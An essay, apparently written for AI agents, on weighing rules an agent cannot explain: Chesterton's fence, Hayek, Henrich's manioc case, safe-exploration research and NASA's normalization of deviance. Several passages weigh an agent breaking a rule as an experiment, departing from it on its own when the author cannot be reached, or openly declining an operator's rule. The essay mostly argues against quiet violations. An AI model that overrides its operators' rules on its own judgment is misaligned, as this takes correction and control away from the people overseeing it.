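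A useful rule is more likely to survive if dropping it soon causes trouble, because people then restore it. If a rule is useless, people are more likely to get rid of it when it is burdensome. The survival of a burdensome rule is therefore better evidence of a function than the survival of one that is easy to follow. The agent will often miss a rule's purpose if the harm it prevents is rare, delayed or falls on someone else, but seldom if the agent has the design documents. If nobody remembers the reason for a rule, that may suggest people no longer depend on it, since those who do have a motive to teach the reason. However, people can also pass on a useful habit without ever having known why it works.

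In *Chesterton's Fence, Bayes' theorem, and the decay of tradition*, the software engineer Gallagher describes being surprised that the principle was controversial among colleagues, and suggests that they start from different experience. An engineer who has investigated many pieces of apparently pointless code, and found nearly every time that they really were pointless, has some reason to think the principle isn't worth the effort. Such a record can replace the calculation above. All the investigated code had survived and had looked pointless, so the share that turned out to have a use is already an estimate of the probability that such code has one. The estimate will be too low if some of the investigations missed a use.

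The agent's clean restart changes the probability only a little. Suppose that a useful rule about restart order would have one of these purposes (the figures are again invented):

- There is a 20% chance that it prevents a crash that would happen at once on half of all breaches.
- There is a 40% chance that it prevents a failure on one breach in 100.
- There is a 40% chance that it prevents harm the agent would never hear about, such as errors in another team's monthly accounts.

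If breaking a useless rule never does harm, one clean breach lowers the probability that the rule has a function from 57% to 54%, and ten lower it to 50%. No number of clean breaches can lower it below 35%, because the agent would also see a perfect record if the harm showed up only in the accounts. If each breach that causes this hidden harm loses 100 minutes of other people's work, then at 35% one more breach loses 35 minutes on average and saves 10. The agent should keep restarting server 7 last until it finds out more.

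### Knowledge that no follower has

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Hayek argues for trusting rules that nobody can explain. He says people act successfully because they adapt to many facts they don't know, by following rules that developed over generations and "whose purpose or origin we often do not know". In his account, a rule could spread without anyone understanding it, because groups that happened to follow it did better than other groups and displaced them.

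Hayek adds that such practices often brought no recognisable benefit to the person who followed them, and prevailed because they improved the group's chances of survival. If so, an agent that compares its own results with and without the rule is measuring the wrong thing. He also warns that an experiment with one part of a social order shows only whether the change fits with everything else as it is now. When the agent restarts server 7 first, every other team still plans its work assuming that server 7 will restart last, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they all dropped the rule.

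Hayek uses a related argument against judging government interventions one at a time. The benefit of an intervention is usually immediate and visible, while the loss consists of things that unknown people would otherwise have done. Anyone who weighs the known gain against the unknown loss will choose the intervention almost every time, so Hayek concludes that the defence of freedom must be "dogmatic". A successful rule violation has the same imbalance, because the agent can see the 10 minutes it saved but not any harm it caused. But this would be true even if there were no harm, so the imbalance is a reason to distrust the agent's comparison, not evidence that the rule is useful.

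Hayek's theory also requires many groups with different rules, and enough time for better rules to replace worse ones. A company with one list of instructions and no competitors running the same servers meets neither condition.

### The manioc case

The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known example of a useful rule that its followers can't explain. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints long passages of his account. Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root, and its bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

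Boiling alone would remove cassava's bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness. But it would leave enough cyanide to cause slow poisoning, which can take years to appear and causes goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) adds that the harmful amounts are too small to taste.

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who concludes that the procedure's goal is to remove the bitterness. She tries leaving out steps, finds that a much shorter method also removes it, and has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family falls ill. Until then, each shortened preparation would have been a successful violation.

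This imaginary mother has done more or less what Chesterton asked. She thought about the rule and correctly identified one use for it, which is removing bitterness. But that doesn't explain why anyone would wait two more days once the bitterness had gone. An agent that thinks it has found a rule's purpose should check whether that purpose explains the whole rule, especially the parts that take the most time or effort. Any unexplained part may serve a purpose the agent hasn't found.

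The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes an outbreak of konzo, a paralysing disease, among people who were already malnourished and too hungry to wait until their cassava was safe. The outbreak shows that cutting the detoxification process short can be disastrous, but not whether people normally complete it on faith.

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that they do. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, because they make the food less bitter and prevent immediate illness. The waiting has no such obvious benefit, so Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the field researcher whose measurements Henrich relies on, whether it affects the taste. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people prefer, and that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort".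 A mother who skipped the wait would have noticed worse bread the same week.

Mercier and Morin accept that Tukanoans may like the sour taste only because they grew up with it, and propose offering both kinds of bread to people from several cultures. Whatever the result, Henrich is still right that the wait protects Tukanoans from a poison they don't know about. But if they wait because they prefer the bread, manioc is a much weaker example of people keeping up a burdensome rule for no reason they can see.

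A rule can also work when its followers are wrong about its purpose. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that the cracks worked as a crude randomiser. Hunters who return to where they last found caribou become predictable, and the caribou learn to avoid those places. A hunter who discovered that bones can't predict the future might have dropped the ritual and caught less. This explanation is plausible but speculative, and Henrich says only that the cracks were probably random.

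One way to look for a rule's hidden function without breaking the rule is to check whether the rule is more common where that function would matter more. Two biologists, Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world to test whether spices protect people from bacteria in food. Recipes from hotter climates, where meat spoils faster, used more spices and more of the ones that kill bacteria best. Similarly, if an operator runs 40 sites and finds the rule about server 7 only at those with a certain type of disk, the disk is a good place to start looking for the rule's function.

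### Why useless rules survive too

A rule's survival is evidence that it serves a purpose only if useless rules tend to disappear, and some of Henrich's own evidence suggests that they may not. In experiments on overimitation, people watch someone open a puzzle box in several steps, some plainly unnecessary. Children and adults copy the unnecessary steps even when they are alone and after the experimenter has told them not to. This habit would preserve a pointless step just as well as a useful one like the two-day wait for manioc.

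Punishment can have the same effect. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that punishment can sustain any behaviour, not just cooperation. Suppose a useless rule wastes 10 minutes of everyone's week. Colleagues impose a penalty worth 60 minutes on anyone who breaks it, and the same penalty on anyone who sees a breach and fails to report it. If a report takes 5 minutes, each person does best by following the rule and reporting those who don't. The rule can last indefinitely, although everyone would gain if they all dropped it together. A newcomer who broke it would do badly only because of the penalty, so a violation that goes wrong isn't always evidence for a rule either.

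*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this conclusion premature because it depends on people punishing those who merely fail to punish, which the paper considers a questionable assumption about real humans. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) also casts doubt on the conclusion. In economic games, people mostly punish those who take advantage of others' cooperation, and only occasionally those who cooperate. If that is typical, everyday punishment preserves cooperative rules better than arbitrary ones, so a rule's survival keeps some value as evidence. Formal organisations may be different, because many discipline staff for any breach, and managers for tolerating one.

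Other rules survive because they suit the people who maintain them. Hayek admired English common law because judges developed it case by case, without a single designer, but he acknowledges that it had this problem. The law on masters and servants, landlords and tenants, and creditors and debtors was shaped largely by one side's views, he writes, and in the first two cases that side also supplied nearly all the judges. He says that even without bias, case law can develop badly and be unable to correct itself, because a judge who reversed it would disappoint people who had relied on earlier decisions. He therefore wanted legislatures to correct it. According to *Hayek's Legacy*, he later said that survival does not make traditions good, just as it does not make cockroaches good.

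A rule that helped its followers survive may still be bad in other ways. The University of Notre Dame page points out that cultural selection needn't favour practices that are more moral, truthful, pleasant or efficient. It also cites John Stuart Mill's view that someone who keeps up a practice without knowing why has "a dead dogma, not a living truth".

### A check on preferring things as they are

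An agent that reasons from survival alone could defend every rule on the list, including rules that contradict what it would have chosen from scratch. People similarly tend to prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

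Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If so, the person needs to explain why the present value is the best one nearby. Few values on a wide range can be better than their neighbours on both sides, so the present one is unlikely to be among them by chance.

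Suppose a rule tells the agent to keep logs for 90 days, and the operator rejects both 60 and 120. She may have a good reason; perhaps the law requires 90 days and storage is expensive. Bostrom and Ord also accept reasons that don't depend on the present value being the best one. The United States might reasonably keep its old units because switching to metric would cost so much, and it can be prudent to leave something alone if a change offers small gains and risks large losses.

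Another acceptable answer is that selection has already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the human heart relative to the body. Hayek and Henrich give this kind of answer for traditions, and Bostrom and Ord specify when it works. Conditions and trade-offs must be the same as when selection took place. Selection must also have had enough time to find the best value, and it must have favoured what we care about. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce, but it harms them in a rich country. A rule about restart order may likewise have been right for servers that the company has since replaced.

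Their extended version, the double reversal test, separates attachment to a particular value from attachment to leaving things alone. Suppose a fault starts deleting logs 30 days early, so the operator raises the setting from 90 to 120 to keep 90 days' worth. Later, an engineer is about to repair the fault, which will make the system keep logs for the full 120 days. If the operator would not want to return the setting to 90, even if doing so took no effort, there is a strong case that 120 would have been better from the start.

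The reversal test needs an opposite direction to try, and a rule that the operator can only keep or drop has none. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that people can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked. But a similar question works for the rule about server 7. If a software update accidentally deleted the rule from the list, would the agent ask the operator to restore it? The rule's long survival would be just as good evidence after the accident as before. If the agent would defend the rule now but wouldn't ask for it back, it is probably favouring the rule just because it is already there.

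### Inherited rules and authored rules

The argument from survival applies to rules that people have had many chances to drop. A rule's age is a poor guide to how many chances they had. A ten-year-old list that 40 sites copied from one template and nobody has looked at since has had very little testing. A three-year-old rule that several operators have questioned, suspended and brought back has passed a much harder test.

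Survival is no evidence about a rule the operator wrote last week, because useful and useless rules of that age are all still on the list. The only evidence left in the calculation is the agent's failure to see a purpose. With the figures from the table's first row, that failure multiplies the odds that the rule has a function by 0.3 / 0.9, or one-third. When the rule's author is known, the starting odds should reflect that author's record. If 19 in 20 of this operator's rules have turned out to serve a purpose, the odds start at 19 to 1 and fall to about 6.3 to 1, which leaves an 86% chance that the rule has a function. Wrongly starting from even odds would put that chance at 25%.

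For a recent rule, then, the evidence is what its author knew when she wrote it. She may have watched server 7 fail, read a warning from the manufacturer, or heard about an accident at another company. She may also have guessed or copied the rule from somewhere else, in which case her good record with other rules is weaker evidence for this one. The agent can often find out by asking her. She might explain that the accounts team copies its figures from server 7 while the other nine restart, which the agent could never have learned from its own clean restarts.

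## How can an agent learn that a rule is wrong?

Asking the operator works only if she knows the answer. She wrote the rule about stopping incoming traffic before a restart because restarts under full traffic used to crash the server half the time. Suppose a software update has since fixed the fault. An agent that always stops the traffic never sees a restart under full traffic, so neither the agent nor the operator learns that the rule is no longer needed. The best argument for letting an agent learn from its violations is that perfect obedience can keep bad rules from being discovered.

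### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a general form of this problem, called the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one. Learners return to options that have gone well and avoid ones that have gone badly, so if they overrate an option, they will try it again and discover the mistake. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) explains that a learner that underrates an option avoids it and so never gets the information that would correct its belief.

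Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect remains even if the learner tries a bad-looking option less often instead of abandoning it. Suppose an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, because ten later results dilute it, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the mean final estimate is −0.14, and 59% of the estimates are negative. Bayesian learners' estimates are correct on average, but most are still too low, and a minority of high estimates offsets them. Denrell mentions research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since those who distrust strangers rarely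 deal with them and so seldom discover their mistake.

Breaking a rule may look worse to an agent under that rule than it really is. Denrell and March find that this bias shrinks if a learner adapts slowly or imprecisely, or has an unreliable memory, because it then goes back to options it had rejected. But such a learner also persists longer with options that really are bad, which is the more harmful mistake if the rule guards against a rare disaster.

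### What it costs to learn by violation

The agent could correct the bias by breaking a rule as an experiment. Suppose it is again 90% sure that one restart in 100 fails, and the alternative is that one in 10,000 does. It skips backups until a restart fails or until it has skipped 366 in a row without a failure, which is enough to change its decision. If a restart fails, it goes back to taking backups.

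If the rationale is true, the average number of skips before the experiment ends is

(1 − 0.99^366) / 0.01 ≈ 97.5

Each skip then loses 40 minutes on average, so the experiment loses about 3,900 minutes. If the rationale is false, each skip gains 9.5 minutes (10 saved, minus 0.01% of 5,000), and the agent can repeat that gain at every later restart.

At 90% belief, the expected loss is 0.9 × 3,900 ≈ 3,510 minutes, and the expected gain is 0.1 × 9.5 = 0.95 minutes per restart. The agent would need about 3,700 restarts to recover the expected loss, which would take ten years at one restart a day. The true figure is somewhat higher because the experiment will sometimes give the wrong result. The agent also keeps the savings while other people lose their work, and nobody has asked them whether they want to take part.

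A larger loss makes the experiment much harder to justify. If a failure destroys 50,000 minutes of work, the agent needs nearly 90,000 restarts to break even. At 100,000 minutes, skipping gains nothing even if only one restart in 10,000 fails, so no number of restarts would be enough to break even. And if the first failure shuts down the company, the agent has no later restarts in which to recover the loss.

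In this example, though, the agent doesn't need to break the rule to learn how often restarts fail. It can still see a restart fail after a backup, because the backup only prevents lost work. So 366 clean restarts with backups are as good evidence about the failure rate as 366 without. Learning by violation would leave everyone about 3,200 minutes worse off, on average, than watching the same restarts with backups in place. The hot stove effect is a problem for rules that prevent the test, like the traffic rule, but not for rules that only soften a failure.

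### When some mistakes are permanent

Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that an agent can make up for any mistake later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which that assumption fails. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so if it can learn only by trying, it has to guess.

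Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about reinforcement learners, which are agents that learn what to do from rewards. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any world that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. (An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would be any better.) They assume that in the real world no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. The argument then has two steps:

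1. The agent must keep trying everything. If it gives up on some action after ten attempts, it ignores a possible world in which the eleventh would bring maximal reward forever. That world looks exactly like the real one until the eleventh attempt, so the agent's experience can't rule it out.
2. If some of the things it tries could destroy it, one of them eventually will. With a 1% risk each time, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

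The only other possibility is that the agent becomes unable to do anything so dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he could never settle the question because he never tried it.

An agent that is certain to discover every bad rule must therefore break every rule again and again, including the ones that keep it running. The theorem covers only agents guaranteed to succeed in every computable world over unlimited time. A Bayesian agent has no such guarantee. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and may then obey some useless rules forever. Cohen and colleagues consider the decision to stop exploring reasonable.

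They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn by letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to do so. In the long run, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor, and it hands over control less and less often. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. It handed over control on about 7% of its steps. Mentee can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs, which the guarantee does not rule out.

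Cohen and Hutter (2020) try to close that gap in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It asks a mentor to take over when she seems likely to do much better, or when every plan of its own might be worth nothing. This agent, too, eventually performs as well as its mentor and almost stops asking.

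Cohen and Hutter also prove that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to specify which events they fear. For almost any such event, there is a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. The likelihood ratio between the two models is 1 until the event occurs, so no run of successes before then can eliminate the zero-reward model. As long as the agent still considers that model, it treats causing the event as worthless.

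The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the calculations are practical only if the models are very simple. The agent also preserves bad precedents as well as good ones. If nobody has ever restarted a server under full traffic, it will leave the first attempt to the mentor. But it can still improve on her in familiar situations. For example, if she chooses between heads and tails by tossing a coin, and heads brings twice the reward, the agent learns to favour heads.

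### When to ask for help

A mentor's time is limited, so the agent needs to know which cases to ask about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of cases. Each choice has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances. The agent never observes them and can learn only by asking the mentor what she would do.

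Their first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern, an agent that asks about a shrinking fraction of cases is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. There are always too many kinds of case it hasn't asked about.

The agent's prospects improve if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and if what she would do in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Plaut and colleagues call the second assumption local generalisation. If a new case is at distance d from one the agent has asked about, copying her action from the earlier case changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number.

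Their agent mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor whenever it is considering an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough case. As the number of cases grows, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of cases it asks about approaches zero. That fraction may shrink very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee allows about 100,000 questions in a million cases if cases differ in only one respect, and about 720,000 if they differ in ten. The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible.

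If there is no mentor, the agent can sometimes do nothing instead. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), an agent can either act, which gains at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstain, which always yields 0 and teaches it nothing. If cases can be strange enough, an agent that always acts in its first case has an infinite expected loss. If every case is very strange, no method does well, because acting risks disaster and abstaining may miss a gain every time. For situations in between, Liaw and Plaut's agent experiments only near familiar cases, where any loss is limited, and stops wherever the results are bad. The more cases it expects to face, the further from familiar cases it may experiment, as with the 3,700 restarts.

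### Testing a rule without breaking it

These results support experiments in which someone has limited the possible loss beforehand. The table lists five ways to test the traffic rule without the agent breaking it on its own initiative.

| Method | How it could work for the traffic rule | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on a copy | Restart a spare server under simulated traffic | Ways in which real traffic differs |
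| Authorised experiment | The operator permits a few restarts under full traffic, with staff standing by | Harm that appears after the experiment |
| Record of costs | Log how much service customers lose each time the traffic stops | How often the server would have crashed |
| Other people's data | Ask companies that run the same software without the rule | Companies that had a disaster and closed |
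| Question to the author | Ask which crashes led to the rule, and on what software | Changes that she hasn't noticed |

A trial on a copy suits the traffic rule well, because ten clean restarts are enough to refute its rationale. It would be much less useful for the rule about server 7. Restarting a copy of server 7 first would cause no trouble, because the accounts team doesn't take its figures from the copy.

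An authorised experiment can reveal such effects, because the operator can warn the other teams and ask them what went wrong. She can also choose the restarts at random, so that the agent doesn't test only the easy ones. If she runs 40 sites, ten restarts at each would produce 400 results within days.

A record of the time and effort a rule takes can't show that the rule is unnecessary, but it does show whether finding out is worthwhile. For the backup rule, the agent can log how long each backup takes and whether anyone needed it. After 366 restarts, the operator might learn that she has spent 61 hours on backups and used none of them.

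Asking the operator is often the easiest way to test a rule. Suppose she would call the backup rule out of date 80% of the time if restarts are now safe, and 5% of the time if they are still risky. If she does call it out of date, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, which is as much evidence as 279 clean restarts would provide. The agent would then need only 87 more clean restarts before skipping the backup became worthwhile, and it can observe those while still making backups.

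### Exceptions and amendments

Once the agent has good evidence that a rule is wrong, it could start making exceptions or ask for an amendment. The nineteenth-century philosopher Sidgwick argues in *Methods of Ethics* that an exception with general reasons behind it is really a new rule, more complicated than the old one. He imagines someone who thinks it right to lie about how he voted in a secret ballot. The man reasons that it is better if the questioner doesn't know, and that if people stop believing such answers, that only helps keep the ballot secret. If these reasons are good, they are equally good for every other voter, so he should want everyone to follow the more complicated rule.

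Suppose the agent has found that it can safely skip backups before routine restarts, which saves an average of 5 minutes each time. Its reasons apply to every other agent in the company. If 100 agents each handle 900 routine restarts, amending the rule would save 450,000 minutes, while one agent quietly making the exception would save only 4,500. The operator can also check the evidence before she changes the rule, and correct the agent if it has missed something.

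Sidgwick contrasts this with an exception that someone justifies by saying that few others will do the same. A single traveller can cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Sidgwick accepts that such reasoning can be sound, but thinks it seldom applies. Society can let anyone who wants to stay unmarried do so, because most people will want to marry anyway, but it can't treat lying the same way, because people's reluctance to lie depends on their believing that it is wrong. An extra request to the shared database resembles the lie. An agent that defends its request by pointing out that the other nine comply can't recommend the same conduct to them.

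Sidgwick also concedes that a utilitarian may have to call some acts right only if they stay secret, and adds that this opinion should be kept secret too. The agent can therefore test its exception by asking whether it would still be a good idea if the operator and the other agents knew about it. If not, the agent has no amendment to propose.

### When the author can't or won't help

The operator may have left the company, but her authority has usually passed to someone else. That person can amend the rule, though Chesterton would want them to look for its purpose first. If the agent can't reach anyone, it can keep following the rule and collect evidence as long as obeying does little harm. Liaw and Plaut's agent can always do nothing without losing anything, but waiting does more harm when an agent's server is corrupting files. In that case, the agent should choose the smallest departure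 from the rule that stops the damage, prefer one that somebody can undo, and report it.

An operator may be available but mistaken. The guarantees for agents with mentors compare the agent with the mentor, so they offer little assurance if she is often wrong. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose. In a less dangerous case, the agent can show the operator its evidence and ask her to reconsider. Suppose it is 95% sure that restarts are safe and she still insists on backups. Obeying her loses about 7 minutes per restart on average (0.95 × 9.5 − 0.05 × 40). That loss is modest, and accepting it leaves the decision with someone who may know things the agent doesn't. If the rule does serious harm, the agent can openly decline to follow it and explain why.

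A few rules are given for dishonest reasons. Suppose an operator is secretly selling customers' data and tells the agent to delete the access logs every night to hide it. Asking her about the rule's purpose is useless, since she would claim a good one anyway. The agent can't learn her motives from a successful violation either. Better evidence would be that she alone benefits from the rule and won't let anyone else examine it. The agent should then report this to someone with authority over her.

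It should also consider that it may have misjudged her. If dishonest operators are rare, most of its suspicions may be false. Keeping the logs and reporting the order does little harm if she is honest, whereas nobody can restore the logs once the agent has deleted them.

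## What have people and organisations learned from violations that went well?

An organisation can have tests, reviews and a procedure for amending its rules, and still relax a rule because breaking it has gone well. NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Each accident began with a kind of damage that the design did not allow for. NASA had known about both problems for years and kept flying, partly because earlier flights with the same kind of damage had returned safely.

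### Challenger's seals

Engineers built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets in sections and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. They designed the joints on the assumption that the rings would not erode. On several flights, hot gas burned away some of the rubber or leaked past it, but the shuttle still returned safely. On Challenger's last launch, a joint failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after take-off.

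In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman writes that if the shuttle had flown with a certain risk and nothing had failed, officials at preflight reviews often accepted this as an argument for taking the risk again. He compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next".

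In one respect, the comparison with Russian roulette understates NASA's mistake. A player who survives a shot hasn't discovered a fault in the gun, but the flights with eroded O-rings had shown that the joints weren't working as designed, and nobody could explain why some rings eroded more than others. Near-misses like these should have raised NASA's estimate of the risk.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before Challenger was lost were only about 1.27 times as probable on the managers' figure as on the engineers', so someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance. That loss, on the 25th flight, was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'.

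In the longer record of solid-fuel rockets, 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials set this record aside because those rockets had carried no crew, but they also relied on history when they cited the success of crewed flights.

Officials also believed they had a safety margin. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to one-third of its radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only after someone cut it one full radius deep. They called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replies that a bridge has a safety factor of three if it can bear three times the expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

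NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the data points behind it were twice the predicted value. A ring predicted to erode through one-third of its radius could therefore easily erode through two-thirds, halving the supposed margin. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, and a ring could leak without eroding much.

### How a strict rule became a loose one

The shuttle's main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman found similar reasoning in the rules for certifying them. NASA seems to have started from a rule of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Under that rule, an engine may run for a certain time only if two sample engines have each run twice as long without a failure. The FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, although a cracked blade can keep running for a while before it breaks.

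NASA found cracks in many blades of one of the engine's fuel pumps, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Feynman suggests that, in the spirit of the old rule, engines should run for only half as long as the samples that failed early, which here would be about 690 seconds. NASA set the limit at 1,375. It defended this limit as cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack found at 1,375 seconds could also have formed soon after 1,100 seconds, the time of the last inspection that found no cracks.

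Finally, some people at NASA argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. An engine with cracked blades was a failure under the first definition and a success under this one, so the record looked better although the engines were the same.

Feynman accepts that the last change may have been safe. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, none of which had broken. The FAA was considering a rule that would allow for the time between a crack and a break, but only where engineers had carefully analysed it for well-tested materials and familiar conditions. NASA and the FAA were considering much the same amendment, but the FAA wanted to know how cracks grow before relaxing its rule.

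### Normalization of deviance

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares Challenger with Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth after insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. She worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident. She calls what happened before both accidents the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something they once considered a fault by their own standards.

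Vaughan explains how the engineers' evidence made this easy. Sometimes a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, which convinced them they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was so unusual that they thought it unlikely to happen again. Other damage happened so often that they took it as a sign the shuttle was performing as predicted. If every result short of a disaster would have reassured them, those results were a poor test of whether the shuttle was safe.

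These flights were not quite violations, because NASA staff departed from the original design standard openly and with approval. That makes the flights more like a series of small amendments than secret exceptions. Vaughan writes that staff believed they had followed all the rules and so done everything possible for safety. Everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and the foam. NASA also stopped flights for faults that it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

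NASA held a four-level review before each launch, in which participants were supposed to challenge one another, yet reviewers repeatedly accepted the O-ring damage. Senior reviewers relied on the project teams for both data and analysis, so they saw the problem as the teams had already defined it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way NASA was organised hid how serious the problem was, without anyone trying to hide it. If an agent takes its evidence to whoever has authority over the rule, and that person reads only the agent's own summary of its successes, they are in much the same position as those reviewers.

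NASA made many changes after Challenger, including recording all anomalies, letting engineers take part in the whole review and giving astronauts a say in the final launch decision. But its safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw, and later decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the improvements. A few days after Columbia was lost, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had struck the shuttle. He said, "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that foam was the cause.

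Two accidents can't show how often this kind of reasoning leads to disaster. The management researcher Catherine Tinsley writes that near-misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. But this doesn't tell us what proportion of near-misses precede a disaster, and investigators seldom study organisations that accepted an odd result and turned out to be right.

### Does success make failure more likely?

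In a 1988 article about Challenger, the organisation theorists William Starbuck and Frances Milliken set out three theories of how a success affects the chance of a later failure. In the first, it has no effect, as with rolls of a die. In the second, it makes failure less likely, because people who succeed are becoming more competent. In the third, it makes failure more likely, because people grow complacent and cut back precautions that seem unnecessary. Starbuck and Milliken called these cutbacks "fine-tuning" and thought they tend to continue until something breaks.

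Suppose an agent drops one more precaution after every 20 clean restarts. The failure rate starts at 0.1% and doubles with each precaution dropped. About 54% of such agents get through 100 restarts without a failure. Their records are accurate, but they took more precautions during those restarts than they take now. The average failure rate over the 100 restarts was 0.62%, while the rate for the next one is 3.2%, about five times as high. Nearly half of these agents will have a failure within the next 20 restarts.

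The main engines provide some evidence for the more hopeful theory. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman credits this improvement to test rigs, careful inspections and a great deal of analysis, which means much of it came from studying failures.

### Near-misses that make people feel safer

Experiments can test whether people draw the wrong lesson from a lucky escape even without a launch schedule to keep. In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near-miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Participants gave the manager credit for good luck, since their ratings after a near-miss were similar to those after a success and significantly different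 from those after a failure.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley looked at people's own choices. In one experiment, they showed participants data about failures and gave only some of them an extra paragraph about near-misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

That can be reasonable when people already knew about the danger. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that participants felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. If so, a supervisor who asks for a probability could get the same answer before and after a near-miss, and would not notice that the person had become more willing to take the risk.

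Studies conflict on how farmers respond to near-misses, according to *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on how Irish agricultural students see the risk of injury. Some studies found that a near-miss made farmers more cautious, though the effect can fade. Others found that it made them think severe injury less likely and feel more in control.

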